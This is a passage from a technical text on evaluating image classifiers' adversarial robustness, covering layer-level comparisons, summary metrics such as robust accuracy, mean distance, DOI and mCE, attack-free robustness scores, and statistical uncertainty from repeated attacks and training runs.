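Comparing a ViT with a convolutional network layer by layer is harder still. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a version of CKA that is sensitive to small-scale features of the representations, and found that a ViT's layers differed more from one another than a ResNet50's. The paper suggests that the outcome of such comparisons may depend on the scale. An evaluator who finds that damage spreads more evenly in one architecture than in the other should repeat the measurement with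 a second method.

### Choosing a layer set

No standard layer set exists. RobustBench measures only the final answer, and studies that look inside networks use very different sets:

| Study | Network | Where it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cianfarani and colleagues | ResNets | every operation, including pooling and normalisation |
| Khalooei and colleagues | small networks | every layer with weights |
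| Kumari and colleagues | convolutional networks | evenly spaced layers, up to the one before the logits |
| Valentim and colleagues | WRN-28-10 and DENSER | selected convolutions, activation functions and block outputs |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | ResNet152 | 54 layers, numbered 0 to 53 |
| Islam and colleagues | ViT-B | 12 blocks, at three points in each |

These papers use "layer" in several senses. ResNet152 is named for its 152 layers with weights, but layer 27 in the transfer experiment is near the middle of the network, so it is not the 27th of those layers. Cianfarani and colleagues number more than 75 layers in their plots of a network that has 28 in its name.

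Because evaluators are free to choose which layers to test, they should fix the set before seeing any results. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. They added random noise to one layer of a small network, retrained the layers after it, and attacked the pixels with a version of APGD at $\varepsilon=0.10$. With noise in the second layer, accuracy was 54% when the noise followed the joint pattern of changes that attacks cause across neurons, and 37% when it matched only the size of each neuron's changes. With noise in the first layer, the accuracies were 49% and 56% respectively. Any trial run to find informative layers should use different images from the final evaluation, and preferably different networks.

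The measuring points should also be comparable across networks. Block outputs are usually the best choice, because most modern networks have them and everything the network computes next depends on them. Measuring every convolution instead would let the number of convolutions, a design detail, change the average without any change in robustness.

Suppose two networks each have four blocks, and the evaluator measures a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when an attack does less damage. For simplicity, every convolution in a block has the same score as the block's output:

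| Block | Convolutions in network A | Score in A | Convolutions in network B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 |

Averaged over all convolutions, network A scores (6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2) / 16 = 0.70 and network B scores 0.60. Averaged over block outputs, A scores 0.55 and B still scores 0.60. A scores higher on the first average because 12 of its 16 convolutions are in the first two blocks, where attacks do little damage in any network.

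When networks have different numbers of blocks, the evaluator can align them by relative depth, for example at a quarter, half, three quarters and the end. These points are the outputs of blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12 in WRN-28-10, which has 12 blocks, and roughly blocks 13, 25, 38 and 50 in ResNet152, which has 50. The match is imperfect because 36 of ResNet152's blocks work at a single image resolution, while WRN-28-10's blocks are split evenly among three resolutions.

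CKA on clean images is another way to match layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that it reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. It is less helpful for matching an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, since Cianfarani and colleagues found little similarity between the two kinds of network.

Any score based on distances between activations needs correcting for their scale and number. A layer with 10,000 neurons produces a larger total change than one with 100 if each neuron changes equally. Dividing by each neuron's standard deviation $\sigma_{l,j}$ on clean images and averaging over the $D_l$ neurons corrects for both:

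$$
\tilde c_l(x)=\sqrt{\frac1{D_l}\sum_{j=1}^{D_l}\left(\frac{h_{l,j}(x+\delta)-h_{l,j}(x)}{\sigma_{l,j}}\right)^2}.
$$

A value of 0.5 means the neurons typically changed by half their usual variation. Neurons that never vary have a standard deviation of zero, so the evaluator has to leave them out.

The evaluator also needs to know how much a harmless change would disturb the same layer. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measure the squared change per neuron and how much it grows at each step from one layer to the next. They set a limit on the growth at each step using images that were cropped, flipped or given random noise. Over 12 combinations of dataset and network, 3.6% of harmless changes and 87.5% of attacks exceeded the limit for at least one step. On average, a single step accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth. All 12 combinations used ResNet or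 VGG networks, so it is unclear whether attacks on a ViT grow as abruptly.

An average over layers can easily hide a concentrated effect of this kind. A minimum preserves it, but adding layers can lower the minimum and never raise it, which puts networks measured at more layers at a disadvantage. Cianfarani and colleagues found that even distant layers are very similar in adversarially trained networks, so measuring twenty layers may give little more information than measuring five. Evaluators should therefore publish the score at every layer in the set alongside any mean or minimum.

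### Why the final answer still decides

Layer scores have no natural threshold for robustness, because the harm from a change at one layer depends on how later layers process it. WRN-28-10 and DENSER lost their overlap at different depths, but both ended with almost no robust accuracy. Showing that one is more robust would require attacks at smaller budgets, where the models still classify some attacked images correctly.

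A layer score also depends on the attack used. Yun and colleagues built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. On a CIFAR-10 network, it scored images altered by AutoAttack higher than clean ones in 99.99% of pairs. They then designed an attack to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the combined system withstood this attack on only 21% to 23% of the images it had initially classified correctly. With an adversarially trained classifier, the figure was about 93%, but Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on the detector have yet to be tried.

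Layer results can still suggest which layer to attack next. If a network withstands AutoAttack but the probe at one layer misclassifies many of the attacked images, the evaluator can target that layer and run the resulting images through the whole classifier. Only the images that the classifier gets wrong lower robust accuracy, because the rest show a change at that layer but not in the final prediction.

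## Turning per-image results into summary metrics

After running the attacks, the evaluator has one distance per test image for each classifier. This distance is the size of the smallest error-causing change that any attack found. A leaderboard has room for only one or two numbers per classifier, so the evaluator has to summarize the distances, and the choice of summary metric can determine which classifier ranks first.

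Suppose an evaluator attacks models A and B on the same five images and finds these $\ell_\infty$ distances, in steps of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Four common summaries of these ten numbers split evenly between the models:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 3/255 | 40% | 100% | B |
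| Robust accuracy at 5/255 | 40% | 0% | A |
| Median distance | 2 | 4 | B |
| Mean distance | 4.8 | 4 | A |

All four results are correct. An attacker with a budget of 3/255 can fool A on three images and B on none, while a budget of 5/255 is enough to fool B on all of them. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to half or less, so it depends only on the image in the middle of the list. If A's two hardest images had distances of 90 instead of 9, its median would still be 2, but its mean would rise to 37.2.

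Published benchmarks differ in the same way. According to Maho and colleagues, RobustBench uses accuracy at a fixed budget, RobustVision uses the median distance, and the benchmark by Dong and colleagues uses whole curves. The choice can also change how real networks rank. In Dong and colleagues' tests with the 20-step BIM attack on CIFAR-10, RSE, a network that adds random noise internally, had a median distance of 0.018, while Convex, a network trained for certified robustness, had 0.016. At a budget of 8/255, however, Convex kept 34.3% accuracy and RSE only 23.5%.

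### The area under the curve

The area under the full robustness curve is the same number as the mean distance, because the curve of a single image with distance $d_i$ is a rectangle of height 1 and width $d_i$:

$$
\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^\infty \mathbb 1[d_i>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i .
$$

Model A's curve stays at 100% for two steps and at 40% for another seven, so the area under it, which equals the model's mean distance, is 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.8.

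An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a distance of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $N$. If A had misclassified image 4 from the start, its mean would be 15/5 = 3.0, below B's. Excluding that image would raise A's mean to 15/4 = 3.75 by ignoring the error.

Many evaluators stop the curve at a maximum budget $c$, as AttackBench does, and the area then equals the average of $\min(d_i,c)$. With $c = 5$, A's area is (2 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 5)/5 = 3.2 and B's is 4, so B wins. They tie at 4 when $c = 7$, and A wins for any larger $c$. The area therefore still depends on a chosen budget, which a table of areas alone does not show.

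A cut-off is still useful, because robustness to changes so large that they alter the true label should not count towards the score. It also limits how much a failed search can distort the mean. Suppose an attack on B misses the small change that fools it on image 5 and finds only one of size 40. B's measured mean rises from 4 to 11.2, while its median and its accuracy at 3/255 stay the same. With a cut-off of 7, the mean would rise only to 4.6.

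The cut-off has to be the same for all classifiers in a comparison. AUREC is used to compare attacks on a single classifier, so its cut-off may differ from one classifier to another.

### Attack success rates and fooling rates

Some summaries, such as the attack success rate, leave out images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. As long as those images stay wrong,

$$
\text{attack success rate}=1-\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .
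$$

This suits a comparison of two attacks on one classifier, because the clean accuracy is the same for both. Between classifiers it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the evaluator adds five more images to the test. Model A labels all of them correctly and has distances of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, while model B mislabels all five before any attack. At a budget of 3/255, the results for the ten images are:

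| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 10 | 5 |
| Right after the attack | 6 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 0% |
| Fooling rate on the five images both got right | 60% | 0% |

B has a perfect attack success rate of 0% but gets half of the images wrong. A developer could even improve this rate by making a classifier worse, because the calculation excludes any fragile image that the classifier mislabels before the attack.

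In Dong and colleagues' results, robust accuracy and attack success rate rank two models differently. Under the DeepFool attack at 8/255, RSE had a robust accuracy of 35.9% and Convex 32.9%. But RSE's clean accuracy was 86.1%, against 66.3% for Convex, so the attack success rates were about 58% for RSE and 50% for Convex, which makes Convex look better by success rate alone.

One remedy is to score both classifiers only on images that both label correctly before the attack. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) do this in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* with a fooling rate $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of these images and $Q$ is the number of them that a classifier gets wrong after the attack. Because both rates are computed on the same images, a difference between them must come from the attack.

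Scoring only the images that every classifier gets right can also mislead. In the last row of the table, the five images that only A can classify no longer count, so A appears far less robust than B although it is right more often at this budget. The effect was small for Gu and colleagues because the networks they compared had similar clean accuracy. It grows with the number of classifiers. Three classifiers that are each right on 80% of the images may share as few as 40% of them, and adding a weak classifier changes the other classifiers' scores by removing images. The shared images also tend to be the easy ones. An evaluator who uses a fooling rate should therefore also report robust accuracy on all images and the size of the shared set.

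Maho and colleagues remove clean accuracy in a different way. They found that accuracy falls almost exponentially as the allowed distortion $D$ grows, and summarise each network by its half-distortion, the distortion that halves its own clean accuracy $\eta(0)$:

$$
\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.
$$

They measure distortion as the root mean square change per colour value, in brightness steps. In their white-box test on ImageNet, AlexNet had a half-distortion of 0.19 and EfficientNet 0.17, so the much older AlexNet looks slightly more robust by this measure. But AlexNet starts from 56.8% accuracy and EfficientNet from 82.8%. If both follow the exponential formula, AlexNet would be 28% accurate at a distortion of 0.19 and EfficientNet 38%. AlexNet would take the lead only at a distortion of about 0.88, where both are about 2% accurate. Ranking them by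 mean distance, $\eta(0)/\lambda$, would reverse the half-distortion order, with 0.16 for AlexNet and 0.20 for EfficientNet.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked their classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. In $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers changed rank by at least five places somewhere along the range. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet classifiers changed rank by at least two places.

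Some of this movement is unavoidable. When the budget is close to zero, the ranking follows clean accuracy. When it is very large, nearly every image fails, so the order depends on the few that are still classified correctly. Rankings at neighbouring budgets can agree well. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) compared AutoAttack's rankings of 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For 17 classifiers, 0.95 corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. Their classifiers all came from the $\ell_2$ leaderboard, whereas Scionis and colleagues mixed networks trained against four different norms, whose curves are likely to differ more in shape.

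Not every crossing between robustness curves matters in practice. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES beats ordinary adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 but loses to it at 0.15. The larger budget lets each pixel value change by up to 38 brightness steps, almost five times the usual limit, and it is doubtful whether images changed that much still match their labels.

### The Defense Optimality Index

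To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) in July 2026. For each image, they take the largest distance that any classifier in a pool $\mathcal M$ achieves. These distances describe an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best member of the pool. The index divides a classifier's area by the area of this imaginary one:

$$
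\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{AUREC}(f)}{\mathrm{AUREC}_{\mathrm{def}}}
=\frac{\sum_{i} d_f(x_i)}{\sum_{i}\max_{m\in\mathcal M} d_m(x_i)} .
$$

Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the imaginary classifier's accuracy reaches zero. No classifier in the pool has a distance above that budget, so each area covers the whole curve and equals the mean distance. On the original five images, the larger of A's and B's distances is 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, with a mean of 6. Model A therefore scores 4.8/6 = 80% and model B scores 4/6 = 67%.

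The index depends on which classifiers are in the pool. If a model C joins with distances of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the best distance for image 1 rises to 10 and the mean of the best distances rises to 7.2. A's index drops to 67% and B's to 56%, although neither classifier has changed. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and have published a fixed reference pool so that new classifiers are all compared with the same models.

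The objection applies to the scores but not to their order. Every classifier's mean distance is divided by the same number, so adding or removing other classifiers can never make B overtake A. The index therefore ranks classifiers exactly as their mean distances do, and adds only a convenient scale from 0 to 100%. The pool can change a ranking only if someone averages the index over several norms or datasets, because each has its own denominator.

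A more serious objection is that the index doesn't show at which perturbation budgets a classifier is robust. In $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, model C19 keeps 70.3% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5 and C9 keeps 58.9%, but C19's index is 59.5% and C9's is 60.4%, because C9 does better at larger budgets. In $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, model I3 keeps 54.1% accuracy at 4/255 and I1 keeps 45.3%, but their indices are almost equal, at 75.0% and 74.1%.

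The choice of CIFAR-10 model depends on how large the attacker's changes are likely to be. For changes of up to 0.5, C19 is the better choice, because C9's slightly higher index doesn't justify losing 11 points of accuracy. C9 becomes attractive only if larger changes are likely and still leave the label intact. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise comparing two defences on the part of the curve that matters for the application.

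The index is at least stable when the attack is given more queries. When the budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, C9's $\ell_2$ score went from 60.3% to 60.4% and C19's from 59.7% to 59.5%. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, all the classifiers ranked in the same order at every query budget.

### Combining several attack families

When the test includes several families, the evaluator has another list to condense. Suppose the evaluator also rotates the original five images. Model A still gets images 1, 2 and 3 right, and model B only image 1:

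| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right after pixel changes of 3/255 | images 4 and 5 (40%) | all five (100%) |
| Right after rotation | images 1, 2 and 3 (60%) | image 1 (20%) |
| Average of the two families | 50% | 60% |
| Lowest family score | 40% | 20% |
| Per-image worst case | 0% | 20% |

The average measures robustness against an attacker who picks a family at random. The lowest family score assumes the attacker must use the same family on every image, and the per-image worst case assumes the attacker can pick the most effective family for each image. Model B does better on the average and the per-image worst case, while model A does better on the lowest family score.

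The per-image worst case is the right figure for an attacker who can try everything, as it is with an ensemble of attacks. But when the list of families is long, it approaches zero and no longer distinguishes between classifiers, as happened with Xia and colleagues' 660 attacks. The lowest family score has a similar weakness, as seen in MultiRobustBench's worst-case leaderboard.

An average also needs weights, even if the evaluator never mentions any. Gu and colleagues tested DeiT-small, a vision transformer, and ResNet50 on images divided into 196 patches. They either let an attacker repaint a patch or damaged patches with common corruptions, averaging over 15 types at the highest severity. Subtracting their fooling rates from 100% gives the share of images that each network still labelled correctly:

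| Change to the image | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial patch | 38.5% | 69.4% |
| 32 corrupted patches | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| 96 corrupted patches | 92.6% | 81.8% |
| 160 corrupted patches | 77.9% | 56.6% |
| 196 corrupted patches | 61.1% | 50.2% |

DeiT-small leads ResNet50 by 73.7% to 70.9% in a plain average of the five rows, four of which are corruptions. If the evaluator first averages the corruptions and then gives that family and the other one equal weight, ResNet50 leads by 70.3% to 60.5%. A plain average gives more weight to a family tested at more strengths, so the evaluator should average within each family before averaging across them.

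### Mean corruption error

For common corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a summary of their own together with ImageNet-C. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a classifier's error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}$ for that of a reference model. The mean corruption error (mCE) over $C$ types is

$$
\mathrm{mCE}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,c}} .
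$$

ImageNet-C's main set has 15 corruption types, each at five severities, and the reference classifier is AlexNet. A score of 70% means that, across the types, the classifier's error averages 70% of AlexNet's. Lower scores are better, and a classifier worse than AlexNet can score above 100%.

The division should stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also gives the reference model influence over the ranking. Suppose A and B face two corruptions, and two possible reference models have opposite weaknesses:

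| | Error on noise | Error on blur | Average error | mCE with reference R | mCE with reference S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 56% | 28% | 42% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Reference R | 80% | 40% | | | |
| Reference S | 40% | 80% | | | |

The mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by a reference model's error on that corruption, then averages the results. The choice of reference can therefore change which model ranks higher. Model B scores better than model A when R is the reference, but worse when S is. R makes half as many errors on blur as on noise, so using it as the reference makes each percentage point of blur error count twice as much as a point of noise error. The DOI averages over images before dividing, so its denominator cannot change the ranking.

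Using AlexNet as a fixed reference makes published scores comparable, but it also makes AlexNet's particular weaknesses part of the metric. An evaluator should therefore also report the plain error rate for each corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from each error rate in the numerator and the denominator. It measures how much corruption raises a classifier's error, and it has the same flaw as the attack success rate. A classifier whose error rises from 50% to 60% gets a better relative score than one whose error rises from 20% to 40%, although the first classifier makes more mistakes on the corrupted images.

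### Scores that need no attack

Strong attacks are slow, so some researchers have tried to estimate robustness without them. Weng and colleagues introduced one such estimate, CLEVER, in 2018. It resembles the linear estimate that FMN uses to choose its first radius, which is the logit gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient (0.5/8 = 0.0625 in the two-pixel example). But CLEVER divides by the steepest gradient in a neighbourhood of the image, instead of the gradient at the image alone, so that no change smaller than the estimate can cause an error.

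Searching the whole neighbourhood is infeasible, so CLEVER samples points in it and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. As Li and colleagues note, the result is an estimate, not a certificate. If the samples miss a steep spot and the estimated maximum is 5 instead of 8, the score becomes 0.1 and overstates the distance. CLEVER avoids the computation an attack requires but shares its main weakness, because gradient masking makes such mistakes likely. A masked network can be flat at most points and change abruptly at others.

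GREAT Score, Li and colleagues' own method, does not use gradients. An image generator produces pictures of known classes, and the classifier labels each in a single forward pass. If the classifier's outputs $f_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and $c$ is the correct class, the score for one picture is

$$
g=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\!\Big\{f_c-\max_{k\neq c}f_k,\ 0\Big\},
$$

and the final score is the average over, for example, 500 pictures. Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the mean $\ell_2$ distance to an error, with misclassified pictures counted as zero.

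The bound cannot hold for every classifier, because rescaling the logits changes the score but not the true distance. With the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier cat photograph, softmax probabilities give a score of 0.94. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to 1.25, the maximum. An undefended network with large logits could therefore score close to 1.25 on every picture and still fail after a tiny change. Li and colleagues support the bound with 20 pictures on which the score stayed below the distance found by an attack, but they used a single adversarially trained network. The score is better understood as a measure of confidence, which may or may not correlate with robustness.

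The score correlates only moderately with robustness. Across 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, its rank correlation was 0.66 with RobustBench accuracy and 0.37 with AutoAttack's results on the same generated images. The classifier with the second-highest score ranked only 13th in RobustBench accuracy. For five ImageNet classifiers, the correlation with RobustBench was 0.8, but five are too few to establish much.

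Li and colleagues also offer a calibrated version, which raises the two CIFAR-10 correlations to 0.90 and 0.69. Calibration rescales the outputs so that the ranking matches the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack as closely as possible. This version therefore no longer avoids using attacks, and its correlations come from the same classifiers used to tune it.

The uncalibrated score is much faster than AutoAttack, taking between 1/800 and 1/2,000 of the time. It also works on online services that return only class probabilities. Li and colleagues used it on six services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. They also ran Square Attack on one of the services, whose accuracy under attack was 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. The score may therefore help an evaluator decide where to attack first.

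*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proposes a measure of how sharply the output probabilities react to small changes in the image. For an image $x$ with class probabilities $p_k$, the Fisher information matrix is

$$
F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}.
$$

A small change $\delta$ shifts the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$. The largest eigenvalue of $F(x)$, written $\|F(x)\|_2$, therefore measures how sensitive the output is in the most damaging direction. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over images to get $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ (lower is better) and average its reciprocal to get $R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ (higher is better).

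They compared both with 20-step attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images:

| Network | PGD success rate | Carlini–Wagner success rate | $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ | $R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.95% | 14.29% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |
| ResNet18 | 89.19% | 22.97% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| ViT-B-16 | 96.97% | 39.39% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.81% | 54.55% | 2.18 | 5.16 |

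$R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ gives the same ranking of the networks as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the ViT ranks ahead of ResNet18 under $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ and last under PGD. The $R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ rankings differ because the two versions of the measure average differently. For VGG16, the reciprocal of $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is about 11, so its $R_{\mathrm{spec}}$ of nearly 100,000 must come mostly from images with an eigenvalue close to zero. One image with an eigenvalue of $10^{-7}$ among 500 would add 20,000 to the average.

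An eigenvalue close to zero can mean that the classifier is robust or merely that it is very confident. Zhang and colleagues prove that $\|F(x)\|_2$ is at most the largest $p_k(1-p_k)$ times the squared norm of the logits' gradient matrix. Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by ten multiplies that squared norm by 100, but the largest $p_k(1-p_k)$ falls from 0.12 to about $2\times10^{-9}$. The upper bound on the eigenvalue therefore shrinks by a factor of more than 500,000, although no prediction changes.

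$R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ agrees even less with attack results when compared across datasets. For a ResNet18, it was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, which suggests that the network was less robust on the medical images, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones. Both attacks were short, so they are a weak standard for judging the measure. Zhang and colleagues did not test $R_{\mathrm{norm}}$ on the RobustBench classifiers, and they present it as a diagnostic tool that complements attacks. Computing it for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took about three times as long as running PGD.

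## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Scionis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 67.9% for C4 and 67.8% for C19, a difference of one image. Their two leading ImageNet networks at 4/255 are also one image apart, at 54.1% and 54.0%. A different sample of images, or another run of the attack or the training, could easily reverse either ranking.

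Five sources of uncertainty affect such figures:

- The test images are only a sample, and other images would give a slightly different percentage.
- Most attacks start from a random point, so a second run may break different images.
- Training starts from random weights and shuffles the images, so training one architecture twice gives two different networks. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.
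- Developers save several versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and publish one. The score depends on how they choose it.
- Attacks miss errors, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Repeating the same attack may never reveal them.

Software versions can also make results differ. Croce and colleagues noticed that a network's clean accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images changed by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images, between versions of the PyTorch and torchvision libraries. They suspect small changes in the image-resizing code, and RobustBench now prescribes fixed versions.

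### When to take the worst case and when to take the mean

When evaluators repeat an attack on one network, they should use the worst case for each image, as with an ensemble of attacks. When they repeat training, they should report a mean and a measure of spread across the runs, because each run produces a separate network and the attacker faces only the one in use.

Suppose an evaluator trains an architecture twice and attacks each network twice on the same six images:

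| | Broken by attack run 1 | Broken by attack run 2 | Broken by either | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | images 1 and 2 | images 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 50% |
| Network 2 | images 1 and 4 | image 1 | 1 and 4 | 67% |

The architecture's mean robust accuracy is 58%. Averaging all four attack runs would give 71%, because a network would still get credit for an image that it classifies correctly under one attack but misclassifies under the other. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of the DEEPSEC benchmark.

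The opposite mistake is to take the worst case over the two networks as well. Four of the six images then count as broken, and the resulting accuracy of 33% is lower than that of either network. This figure would be correct only if the attacker could choose which network classifies each image. It also tends to fall as more networks are trained, so a careful developer who trains ten would look worse than one who trains only one.

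Reporting only the best training run overstates the score others can expect from training the same architecture, though the score may be accurate for that one network. If the scores of five runs follow a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

### How much the test images matter

If the $N$ test images are a random sample and $\hat p$ is the measured robust accuracy, an approximate 95% interval is

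$$
\hat p\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}} .
$$

About 95 of 100 such samples would give an interval that contains the accuracy the same attack would measure on an unlimited supply of similar images. Near 50% robust accuracy, the usual sample sizes give these intervals:

| Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

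C4's 67.9% therefore has an interval from 65.0% to 70.8%, which is almost 60 times as wide as its lead over C19. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many images, and an interval of ±0.1 points near 50% would require nearly a million.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Scionis and colleagues' network C16 failed on all 1,000 images at 8/255, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. But a network with a true accuracy of 0.3% would also fail on all 1,000 images about 5% of the time. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

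Comparing networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images involves no sampling error if the question is only which network does better on those images. Sampling error matters when evaluators use the result to predict performance on new images. A confidence interval for that prediction assumes that the new images resemble the test set, and images uploaded to a real filter may not.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

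A comparison can be much more precise than the separate accuracies, because both classifiers face the same easy and hard images. Suppose classifiers A and B have these results on 1,000 images:

| | B robust | B not robust |
|---|---|---|
| A robust | 480 | 45 |
| A not robust | 25 | 450 |

A keeps 52.5% accuracy and B 50.5%, a difference of 2.0 points. The 930 images on which they agree do not affect the difference. If $b$ images are robust only on A and $c$ only on B, the 95% interval for the difference is

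$$
\frac{b-c}{N}\ \pm\ \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,},
$$

which is 2.0 ± 1.6 points here. If the evaluator had tested A and B on two independent samples of 1,000 images, the interval would be about ±4.4 points and the difference could easily be chance.

McNemar's test uses the same 70 images. If A and B were equally robust, each image would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur only about 2% of the time. The usual approximation is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which here is 400/70 = 5.7. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

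C4 leads C19 by one image, which is no evidence that it is more robust. A one-image lead is never significant, however many images the two classifiers disagree on, because an odd number of disagreements cannot split more evenly. C4's twelve-image lead over C6 would be significant if the two disagreed on about 30 images or fewer. The published accuracies do not show how many images they disagreed on, so evaluators should publish the result for every image.

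The paired bootstrap also works for summaries such as the median distance, which McNemar's test cannot compare. The evaluator draws 1,000 images from the test set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps both classifiers' results for each drawn image together. The evaluator calculates the difference between the classifiers on this sample, then repeats the procedure, for example 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

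The bootstrap works poorly for a quantity that depends on a single image, such as the budget at which a robustness curve reaches zero. About 37% of bootstrap samples omit the image that is hardest to attack, and the curve then reaches zero at too small a budget. An evaluator who compares areas under curves should therefore fix the cut-off before resampling.

### Repeating the attack

Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks:

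| Dataset and norm | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation | In test images | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 1.6 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 1.8 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.5 | 1.6 hours |

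For networks like these, the choice of attack seed matters far less than the choice of test images. An evaluator with a few spare hours of compute will usually learn more by running a different attack than by adding a fifth seed.

Results may vary more for defences that alter the image before classifying it. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports three evaluations each for nine networks with such defences, and the results mostly varied by around 0.1 points. The spread can also be large when an attack barely works. One run may not be enough, as with the network whose accuracy fell to 7.40% only after 30 restarts.

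### Repeating the training

Adversarial training takes much longer than an attack, so few papers repeat it more than five times. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of ordinary adversarial training and five of its own method, ADR. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports three runs for each of four methods, tested with an attack that changes up to 20 pixels.

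| Training | Runs | Attack | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 5 | PGD, 100 steps | 52.6% | 0.18 points |
| The same with ADR | 5 | PGD, 100 steps | 54.91% | 0.13 points |
| Uneven CIFAR-100 | 5 | PGD | 22.31% | 0.15 points |
| Four methods against sparse attacks | 3 each | Sparse-AutoAttack | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 points |

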